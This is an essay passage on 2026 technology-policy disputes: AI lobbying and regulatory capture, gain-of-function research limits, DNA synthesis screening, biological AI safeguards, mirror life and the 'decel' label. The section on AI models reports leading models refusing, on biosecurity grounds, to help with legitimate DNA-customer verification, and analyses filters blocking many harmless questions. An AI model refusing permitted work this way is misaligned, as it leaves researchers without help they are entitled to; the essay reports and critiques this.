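Most AI lobbying seems to aim at weaker rules. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of AI policy specialists in early 2024, none of whom worked for companies that develop general-purpose models. Most worried that the industry would get weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. One specialist thought developers weren't yet trying to shut rivals out because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares. Another said such barriers hardly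 matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The $5 million audit would add only 0.5% to that cost, though it would still matter to firms that build smaller models.

A former congressional staffer has said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much. *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on the blog AI Central, makes this charge about the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord calls for internal monitoring, a verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee, most of which the leading developers already have. It is voluntary, but it suggests that such measures might later become law. Such a law could be too weak to restrain the leaders and still be expensive for everyone else.

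*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 examples of capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI law and three international summits. One of the two most common kinds was spreading claims such as "regulation stifles innovation". The paper counts such arguments as capture even if they changed no law, so its figure shows how widespread these arguments are rather than how often they succeed.

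Both sides spend heavily on politics. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* cites a Wall Street Journal report that technology companies had put more than $100 million into political committees friendly to the AI industry ahead of the 2026 elections. Andreessen's firm is one of the main donors to the largest of these committees. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, less than OpenAI, Meta or Google. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safety rules.

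Opponents of regulation expect to profit too. Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) reports that investors and founders at an October 2026 event, which Andreessen's firm helped to organise, said light regulation would bring higher profits to companies selling AI for defence and security. Sacks says he has sold most of his AI holdings, but in July 2025, while he was advising the White House, the investment firm he co-founded invested in an AI company that serves government contractors. Townhall points out that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, also funds groups that want regulation. But Tallinn was funding research on existential risk years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have started in order to protect that investment.

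### What a motive proves

Andreessen himself writes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that people should judge the arguments on their merits. A motive matters mainly when we have to take somebody's word, as when a company says that a model nobody outside has seen is dangerous. How far its warning should change your mind depends on how much likelier the company was to give it if the danger is real:

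new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it isn't)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. If the company would certainly warn you of a real danger, but would also warn you one time in four when the model was safe, its warning raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If it would give the same warning either way because fear is good for business, the odds stay at 1 to 9. Burry's suspicion is therefore a reason to ignore the warning, but not to think the model is safer than you did before.

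Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the companies' word, such as outside investigators' findings on the attack on Hugging Face. Likewise, the investments of people who profit from light regulation are a reason not to rely on their assurances that a model is safe, but they don't affect whether a $5 million audit would ruin a start-up.

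## Do limits on research with dangerous pathogens do more harm than good?

Investors who object to AI safety rules may hope to profit from weak ones. Virologists who object to limits on their research also have an interest, since they depend on government grants, but they know more about the work than most people who want to restrict it. Most of them accept strict safety rules but complain that American officials have defined the restricted work so loosely that the limits also stop ordinary disease research.

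The dispute began in 2011, when the public learned that two teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Critics feared that an accident or theft could release a version that spread between people. The experiments led to a year-long halt in H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

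### What the 2014 pause stopped

In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government storeroom near Washington. In October the government stopped funding new studies that could make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause the severe lung diseases SARS and MERS more dangerous, and asked scientists already doing such studies to halt them voluntarily, as MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reported. The pause covered only work that would make these viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily through the air among mammals, according to a statement by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding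 pause on gain-of-function research*.

The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH let ten of them resume early, five on flu and five on MERS, but the other eleven stayed on hold for three years. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina had been trying to study MERS in mice, which researchers needed for testing drugs and vaccines. NIH exempted several MERS projects after about two months.

Nobody has identified a patient who died because of the pause, though the victims of any delay are hard to trace. Some of the most useful work continued, including research on MERS that was published in 2017, during the pause, and later guided the design of several COVID-19 vaccines. A narrow limit with quick exemptions seems to have greatly disrupted a few laboratories but done the public rather little harm.

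### From review to prohibition

NIH ended the pause in December 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services began to review the riskiest proposals one at a time. The new framework covered experiments likely to create an enhanced pathogen that would spread widely and cause severe disease, but it exempted surveillance and vaccine development. Officials sent only a handful of projects through this review and approved flu studies by Fouchier and Kawaoka.

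Then COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan, where a laboratory had studied bat coronaviruses partly with American money. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that NIH staff referred some of that work to a committee during the pause, and the committee let it proceed. No one has proved where the pandemic virus came from. Many virologists think it came from animals, while the FBI and the CIA lean towards a laboratory origin, the CIA with low confidence.

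The suspicion still influenced policy. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules, which Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies. The rules would have covered dangerous pathogens generally, as well as those with enhanced pandemic potential, and put more projects through special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. They were due to start on 6 May 2025 but never took effect. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

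Trump's order ended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and required agencies to suspend such funding elsewhere until they had a new policy. NIH (2025) refused to consider exceptions and gave universities until 30 June to search their projects for such research. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of HIV and tuberculosis. At least 22 of the suspended awards were for tuberculosis research.

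NIH scientists had tried to keep the list shorter. In a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH complained that the scientists had "inappropriately" decided which projects were really dangerous, when their job was to name every project that might be. A senior official ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. That is defensible for a short emergency review, but the pause has not been short.

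The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, and making it resistant to drugs or vaccines. A single independent board will review research that might fall under the ban. For now, the ban does not cover work at American institutions with no federal funding, though officials are considering further rules.

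NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project paused until the agency had written its own guidance and the board had been set up. The guidance was due on 17 November, but in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still showed the projects as paused and advised universities to watch for guidance. By then, some laboratories had waited more than sixteen months for a decision on whether their work was dangerous.

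### What longtermists did and did not do

Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, has given well over $100 million to biosecurity. It made its largest early grant in 2017, giving $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The centre's director, Tom Inglesby, had called for a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments in 2014, so the grant was not the source of his view. The centre's staff later advised officials to tighten the 2017 framework, and longtermist money probably supported some of the thinking behind the 2024 rules. But one of the centre's scholars, Gigi Gronvall, joined virologists in warning against overregulation.

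Ord's *The Precipice*, published in 2020 after both the pause and the 2017 framework, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about one in 30 over the next century. It used a history of laboratory escapes to show that even the safest laboratories fail. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work Open Philanthropy has supported, told a Senate hearing in 2022 that finding and publicising viruses capable of causing a pandemic would help anyone who wanted to start one. He also criticised an American programme to search for unknown viruses abroad, which the government ended in 2023. The programme's end is the clearest case of influence, though Esvelt shared that influence with other experts and White House officials.

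Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* traces the 2025 order instead to the argument over COVID-19. Longtermists such as Toby Ord are therefore not to blame for its effect on tuberculosis grants. The same argument also affected research that nobody had called gain-of-function. Kaiser, in *Pandemic vaccine research canned*, reported that NIH had cancelled a network of centres studying emerging infections, and suggested that it was vulnerable partly because a group that had worked with the Wuhan laboratory ran one of the centres.

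### What virologists object to

In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), Felicia Goodrum and more than 150 other virologists argued that critics had confused reasonable questions about safety with uncertainty about where COVID-19 came from. They pointed out that "gain of function" describes a very common kind of experiment, used for example to make viruses that attack tumours and to learn how drugs stop working. A follow-up paper in 2024, which Gronvall and Goodrum signed, accepted the need to review safety rules but warned that careless rules would slow the research that had produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year.

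The tuberculosis suspensions are the best evidence for the critics' complaint. Officials flagged twelve of the awards because the order covers research that gives a germ resistance to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies looked for the genes that already let tuberculosis resist drugs or escape the immune system, and some tried to weaken the germ. Even a strain that escaped from a laboratory would spread slowly, over months and years, alongside millions of natural infections. Stopping this work therefore seems unlikely to make anyone safer.

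The 2026 policy improves on the order in one respect, because officials exclude outcomes that experts think are technically possible but highly unlikely, and doubtful projects go to the board instead of being stopped for good. But the policy can still apply to a project because it might cause trade losses in an important farm product, so a rule that most people associate with pandemics could cover a study of a crop disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) thinks closing down these broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

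The penalties worsen the effects of the vague rules. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might be covered. One who wrongly answers no can lose her federal funding for up to five years, while a wrong yes leads to a review that should take about 90 days. A sensible researcher will therefore answer yes whenever she is unsure, and the board will spend much of its time on harmless projects. Others, particularly young researchers who need to publish soon, will choose a different subject. Virologists say that people will leave the field for this reason, which is plausible but hard to measure.

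Virologists also say that officials ignore existing oversight. In July 2025 ASM led a letter pointing out that the suspended research had already been carefully reviewed. This is true of the tuberculosis grants, but past review is less reassuring for the riskiest work. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the 2017 framework did not explain how likely a dangerous result had to be before officials should refer a project for review. The old rule was also vague, then, and probably let through projects that deserved a closer look.

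Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Whether that would be enough depends on how often laboratories with good facilities and well-trained staff still have accidents.

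### How often do germs escape?

Dangerous pathogens escape from laboratories fairly often, usually without much harm. American laboratories holding the most closely regulated germs and toxins reported 727 thefts, losses and releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven workers became infected, none of them with flu. None died or infected anyone else.

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories and killed people. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably come from a laboratory in her building. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic had ended, and the Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one before officials contained it. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to one from the 1950s, which suggests that it came from a frozen sample, perhaps released in a vaccine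 trial. It killed about 700,000 people by a common estimate, though laboratories rarely start flu pandemics.

Accident records are also incomplete. Current rules require institutions to report accidents in research with genetically altered material (NIH, 2026). In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its oversight to natural germs that make people ill. Separate rules already cover the most dangerous of those, but more complete reporting would help everyone in this dispute.

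Inglesby and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, published the best-known estimate of the risk in 2014. They found four infections in about 2,000 years of work by American high-containment laboratories, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Using models of how outbreaks grow, they estimated a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a transmissible flu strain would start a pandemic. They concluded that a laboratory working on such a strain would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths a year on average.

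Fouchier replied that his own laboratory was far safer than the ones in the records. His staff had flu vaccinations, antiviral drugs and special training, and worked inside several layers of containment. He multiplied the protection he expected from each measure and calculated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the safeguards gives the right overall risk only if the safeguards fail independently. In 2014 CDC staff sent another laboratory a sample of mild bird flu without noticing that they had contaminated it with H5N1. Any precautions that depended on knowing which virus was in the tube would have failed at the same time. Fouchier was right that a specially built laboratory is safer than an average one, but nobody can know that anything people run is as safe as his calculation implies.

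### One laboratory for one year

Suppose a laboratory works for a year with a flu strain that could spread between people. An infected worker has a 10% chance of starting a pandemic, and the pandemic would kill 20 million. Then

expected deaths = chance of an infection × 10% × 20 million

Suppose also that the laboratory's findings save an average of 20 lives a year, perhaps by helping officials choose better vaccines. This figure is invented but not low, since few laboratories measurably reduce the hundreds of thousands of deaths flu causes each year.

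| Chance of an infection in a year | Expected deaths | Lives saved by the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (Lipsitch and Inglesby) | 4,000 | 20 |
| 0.001% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.0001% | 2 | 20 |

At the accident rate in the American records, the research would kill 200 people for each one it saves. If the laboratory were 2,000 times safer and the other assumptions stayed the same, the research would save ten people for each one it killed.

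No laboratory could prove from its own record that infections happen there less than once in 100,000 laboratory-years. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 laboratory-years without an infection. Defenders of a laboratory therefore have to argue from the design of its building and the training of its staff, as Fouchier did, and critics have to argue from accidents at other laboratories.

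A longtermist would also count the chance of extinction. If one such pandemic in 10,000 ended humanity, and the future would otherwise hold a hundred trillion people, Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, then even at the safest rate in the table the year's work would mean an expected loss of about 1,000 future lives. A longtermist would therefore forbid work that other people would allow, unless the research also made extinction less likely. At the recorded rate, the expected deaths among people alive today are reason enough to reject the experiment, without considering the far future.

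The calculation applies to very few laboratories. For tuberculosis, the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic is close to zero, and so are the expected deaths. A 2016 risk assessment that NIH commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific found that only a small part of gain-of-function research could substantially increase the risk of a pandemic.

### What have the disputed experiments produced?

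The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson has campaigned for years against the riskiest gain-of-function research. *Headwinds and harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) responds to a newspaper article in which W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued that America needs gain-of-function research to fight pandemics. Wain-Hobson accuses them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asks for a single example of the dangerous kind helping anyone develop a test, a drug or a vaccine.

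He fully supports research on natural viruses. When an infection spread between people on a cruise ship from Tierra del Fuego, scientists recognised the Andes hantavirus. They could reassure the public because they already knew, from studying the virus as it occurs in nature, that it passes between people only with difficulty.

Defenders of the ferret experiments usually argue that they help with surveillance. If scientists know which changes help bird flu spread among mammals, they can look for those changes in wild birds and cattle and prepare vaccines against the strains that have them. Health agencies do use this kind of information. Lipsitch and others reply that the same change can have different effects in different strains, so a list of worrying changes may miss a dangerous strain. After fifteen years, the benefit is modest for experiments that critics fear could kill millions of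 people.

A better example for the defenders is remdesivir. Baric's laboratory tested it in 2017 in mice infected with a SARS virus previously adapted to mice, and doctors later gave it to COVID-19 patients. Adapting a virus to another animal changes its host range, which is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. Wain-Hobson could say that a virus adapted to mice does not endanger people and so does not count. He may be right, but then defenders would find his challenge difficult to meet, because any experiment that turns out to be useful and safe will seem not to have been the dangerous kind.

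A ban on American funding might not stop Fouchier's ferret experiments, because he works in the Netherlands and another government could pay for them. The ban would still remove American money and approval, which matters for expensive research with few other sponsors. That loss would harm tuberculosis research, which also has few sponsors.

Lipsitch thinks officials could apply the 2026 policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. Officials could test any criteria before enforcing them by having several panels of scientists apply them to the same twenty old projects, including the ferret studies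 and some of the tuberculosis grants. If the panels could not agree about tuberculosis, officials could hardly expect a researcher to judge correctly whether such work counts as dangerous under threat of losing five years' funding.

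## Should DNA synthesis, biological AI models and mirror life be restricted in advance?

The limits on pathogen research mostly affect scientists who depend on grants. Many biosecurity specialists, including longtermists, also want to control tools that could help someone outside a supervised laboratory make a dangerous pathogen, mainly custom-made DNA and AI models with extensive biological knowledge. Many biologists also want nobody to build mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist. None of these has caused a catastrophe, so critics can fairly ask how much the restrictions would burden honest researchers and whether they would stop anyone else.

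### Checking orders for DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Researchers use such DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and cancer treatments. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists synthesised poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and that private companies then began trying to prevent misuse.

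*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes two checks on orders. The company compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and it verifies who the customer is. If the sequence raises an alarm, staff ask whether the customer has a good reason to order it. A university group that has published on a virus will probably get its order once staff find its papers. A start-up developing a test for the same virus may have published nothing, and companies have no agreed standard for what evidence it should provide.

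Most checks on DNA orders are cheap, but a few are expensive. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates for gene-length orders of £0.10 for checking the sequence and £0.95 for checking the customer. Checking the customer costs £73 if the sequence raises an alarm. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) cites a much higher average of $15 an order.

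A $15 check adds little to the price of a long gene, but laboratories also use huge numbers of short pieces that cost a few dollars each. One American supplier ships about 90,000 of them a day. Checking each one separately would cost $1.35 million a day, though the real bill would be lower because many pieces go out in the same order. Cerles and colleagues still suggest exempting pieces shorter than 30 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) and saving the strictest checks for those of 50 or more.

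In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, admits that screening is costly and delays some orders. But *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that most people who commented on an update to the American guidance did not call it an undue burden. Many of them said the greatest cost was paying experts to review harmless orders that had been flagged. AI may reduce the cost of checking customers. Acelas and colleagues found that an AI model with a human reviewer was about as accurate as a person working alone and cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04. They tested only 41 customer profiles, and one of the researchers works for a company that sells screening software.

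Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory, because a company that skips it can win orders from one that doesn't. Yandle would look for companies that stand to profit from the rule, and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture among the policy's risks. But the companies asking for the rule already pay for screening, and the rule would remove the disadvantage this gives them. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15% of the world's providers screen orders. Rose and colleagues say members of the industry's voluntary scheme hold most of the market, so the providers that don't screen are probably small.

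Support for compulsory screening goes well beyond longtermists. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require it, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported. The Institute for Progress, which usually campaigns against delay, published a screening strategy the same month.

### What Washington decided

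In April 2024 the Biden administration announced that, starting a year later, scientists with federal research money would have to buy DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, in the same executive order that stopped funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rule, but they took 18 months. In early October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned that a stricter stage of the old framework was about to begin without the guidance that officials had promised.

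The replacement came on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that a federal standards agency has verified. New machines must refuse any job that the software has not cleared. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole university.

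Scientists cautiously welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards agency would get enough money to do the work. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its terms vague and expected it to give university biosafety officers much more work. Gronvall pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, and would put more money into vaccines and hospitals.

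The policy does not cover people without federal funding. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that these people do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require all providers to screen, and the House has its own bill, but neither had passed by mid-November. Britain was considering a screening law, and the European Union was still drafting one.

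The best objection to DNA screening rules is that they may inconvenience honest buyers without stopping a skilled attacker. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, take this seriously even though their organisation, Sentinel Bio, exists partly to promote screening. They say that new laboratory methods and AI have already forced them to change their plans, and that they would make screening a lower priority if it stopped working well. Screening can still be worthwhile even if it stops only careless or less skilled people, because nearly all customers still get their DNA.

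### What AI models learn and answer

AI developers can limit biological misuse mainly by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, making the model refuse certain questions, or giving only vetted people access to its full abilities.

The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained Evo 2, a model it released in 2025, on the genomes of a vast range of living things but deliberately left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As intended, the model performs poorly on those viruses. Researchers have nevertheless used a related model to design new viruses that attack bacteria, which might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The omission makes Evo 2 less useful to scientists working on vaccines against human viruses. The omission is also an imperfect barrier, because anyone can download the model and try to train it further.

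Refusals by AI models cause more complaints, because biologists run into them during ordinary work. Acelas and colleagues had to leave several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, out of their study because they often refused, on biosecurity grounds, to help check customers ordering DNA.

A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still block a lot of legitimate research, because so few users mean harm. Suppose people ask a model ten million questions about biology, ten of them from somebody planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. This would be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to a pandemic, but it would achieve nothing if the attackers could have found the same answers in a textbook.

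Letting approved users past the filter reduces this problem. Anthropic, which tightened its biological filters in May 2025, can exempt people who need to ask such questions for their work. A virologist at a famous university will probably get approval more easily than a student in Lagos or a founder working alone, so companies should say what evidence they accept and how quickly they will decide.

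By late 2026 most of these controls were still the companies' own choices. European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they do so. The British government was considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and institutions that hold large collections of genome data, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. In October the government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's biological defences, with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Buterin's programme would favour this kind of spending.

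### Did AI help beginners in the laboratory?

AI systems now outscore virologists with doctorates on written questions about laboratory procedures. But people learn much of laboratory work by doing it, so a beginner with good instructions may still fail. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks like those involved in working with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

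Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

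The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn beginners into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that the trial probably would not have clearly shown even a doubling of the success rate from AI. It also did not test people who already had some training, who might benefit more.

The trial does not settle the question for 2026 models either, which are considerably more capable. Restricting them because of what they might do assumes that a trend will continue, and Masrani is right that trends can stop. But the trial took months to run and publish, so governments that always wait for such evidence will be making rules for models that people have already replaced.

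### Mirror life

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be uniquely dangerous. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules and might not detect a mirror one. Most viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants with little to hold it back. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks, according to Patrika's *वैज्ञानिकों ने ‘मिरर लाइफ’ सूक्ष्मजीवों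 पर शोध को रोकने की अपील की*. The group asked scientists not to create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to fund such work.

Other scientists doubt that the danger is so great or so close. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports the group's own estimate that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and notes that it would find fewer usable nutrients. British government advisers thought its reversed structure might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared restricting the work now to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

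Both sides want research on single mirror molecules to continue. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. The two sides disagree mostly about the steps between single molecules and a mirror cell, especially building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that make proteins. A mirror one could produce large mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also bring scientists much closer to a mirror cell. Some would therefore stop before building one, while others would prohibit only the creation of a cell that can live and reproduce by itself. Stopping before the ribosome leaves a wider margin for error but gives up some possible medicines. The later limit keeps those medicines, but if scientists worked right up to it, a careless or malicious group might need only a little more work to make a living mirror cell.

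The July 2026 US policy on high-risk research matches the position of Adamala's group on mirror organisms themselves. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson points out a footnote that lists creating them among the prohibited experiments. This ban, like the rest of the policy, covers only federally funded work.

Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary rule, which requires proof of safety first, because it can block vaccines as well as dangers. That objection is weaker for mirror bacteria, since nobody is dying for lack of them. Their main practical use would be in factories that grow bacteria to make drugs and chemicals, where they could resist the viruses that sometimes ruin a batch. If making them proved to be a mistake, it might also be impossible to correct. John Glass, a prominent synthetic biologist, says absolute biological containment does not exist,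 according to HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»*.

### When effective altruists wanted to hurry

Effective altruists have also campaigned against caution in medicine, including by supporting human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease. If 1% of unvaccinated people catch it in a few months, researchers need 15,000 people on placebo to see 150 cases. In a challenge trial, if half of the placebo group catch it, researchers would see 25 cases among 50 people on placebo within weeks.

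In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines. Effective altruists helped found and support 1Day Sooner, a group that signed up tens of thousands of people willing to be infected. Lipsitch has also spent years trying to restrict dangerous flu experiments, and Sophie Rose, a co-founder of 1Day Sooner, is the lead author of the paper on securing DNA synthesis. Supporting challenge trials is consistent with supporting these restrictions, because a volunteer in a challenge trial mainly risks her own health, while an escaped flu virus endangers people who never agreed to the experiment.

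Opponents of COVID-19 challenge trials objected that doctors had no reliable treatment in 2020 and knew little about the disease's lasting effects. They said that results from healthy young volunteers might not apply to the old, who were most likely to die. Britain approved the first one only in February 2021, after it had begun vaccinating people. The researchers exposed 36 volunteers to the virus to learn how the disease develops. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. The study came too late to speed up the first vaccines, and an earlier one might not have saved much time, because the virus was spreading so fast that ordinary trials finished quickly.

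Challenge trials have helped more with typhoid. In 2017, Oxford researchers reported that a new vaccine cut infections by about half in a trial of roughly a hundred volunteers, and the World Health Organization recommended it the next year.

1Day Sooner later campaigned for health agencies to distribute a new malaria vaccine faster, arguing that children were dying while doses sat unused. Andreessen makes the same kind of argument about AI, but the malaria vaccine already existed and had passed its trials. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of the work on biosecurity, also started a $120 million fund to promote economic growth and faster scientific progress.

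## Who gets called a "decel", and who wants AI slowed in 2026?

Many accelerationists call anyone who wants any technology slowed a "decel", but effective altruists who campaign for faster vaccine trials hardly oppose technology in general.

### How the insult spread

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist", and accelerationists on Twitter were using it by 2023. Two similar words are older. "Doomer" was internet slang for someone who expected society to collapse, before it came to mean someone who fears AI. "Safetyist" comes from "safetyism", a word that Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt used in a 2018 book about American universities for a culture that treats safety as sacred. By September 2026, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion, had a heading about "the safetyists" breaking containment that didn't explain who they were.

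The insult "decel" entered company politics in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and briefly put Emmett Shear in charge. Shear had written two months earlier that if AI was developing at a speed of 10 and a pause meant 0, he would aim for 1 or 2. Accelerationists called him a decel and a doomer. Officials adopted some of the same language. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

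Accelerationists have used words like "decel" for people who want very different things. In 2023 their targets included Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and Shear, who wanted development to continue more slowly. In 2024 the targets included supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that would have required safety plans and audits. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" alongside "de-growth", the idea that rich economies should stop growing or shrink.

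Using a single label for different positions helps the person who uses it, because an argument against the most extreme position then seems to refute the others. For example, ending growth would leave poor countries poor, but that is no objection to an audit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a related complaint about the latest dispute. He says that because nobody has settled what "pacing" means, opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, while supporters promise benefits it might not bring.

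The labels also obscure a disagreement about how fast AI will progress. In August 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, pointed out that people who want AI to go "fast" often mean a speed that is high by historical standards but "not all that fast". Suppose one person expects AI research to double in speed and opposes any limit, while another expects it to become ten times as fast and wants to limit it to three times. The second person would be called the "decel", though her limit would allow faster progress than the first expects.

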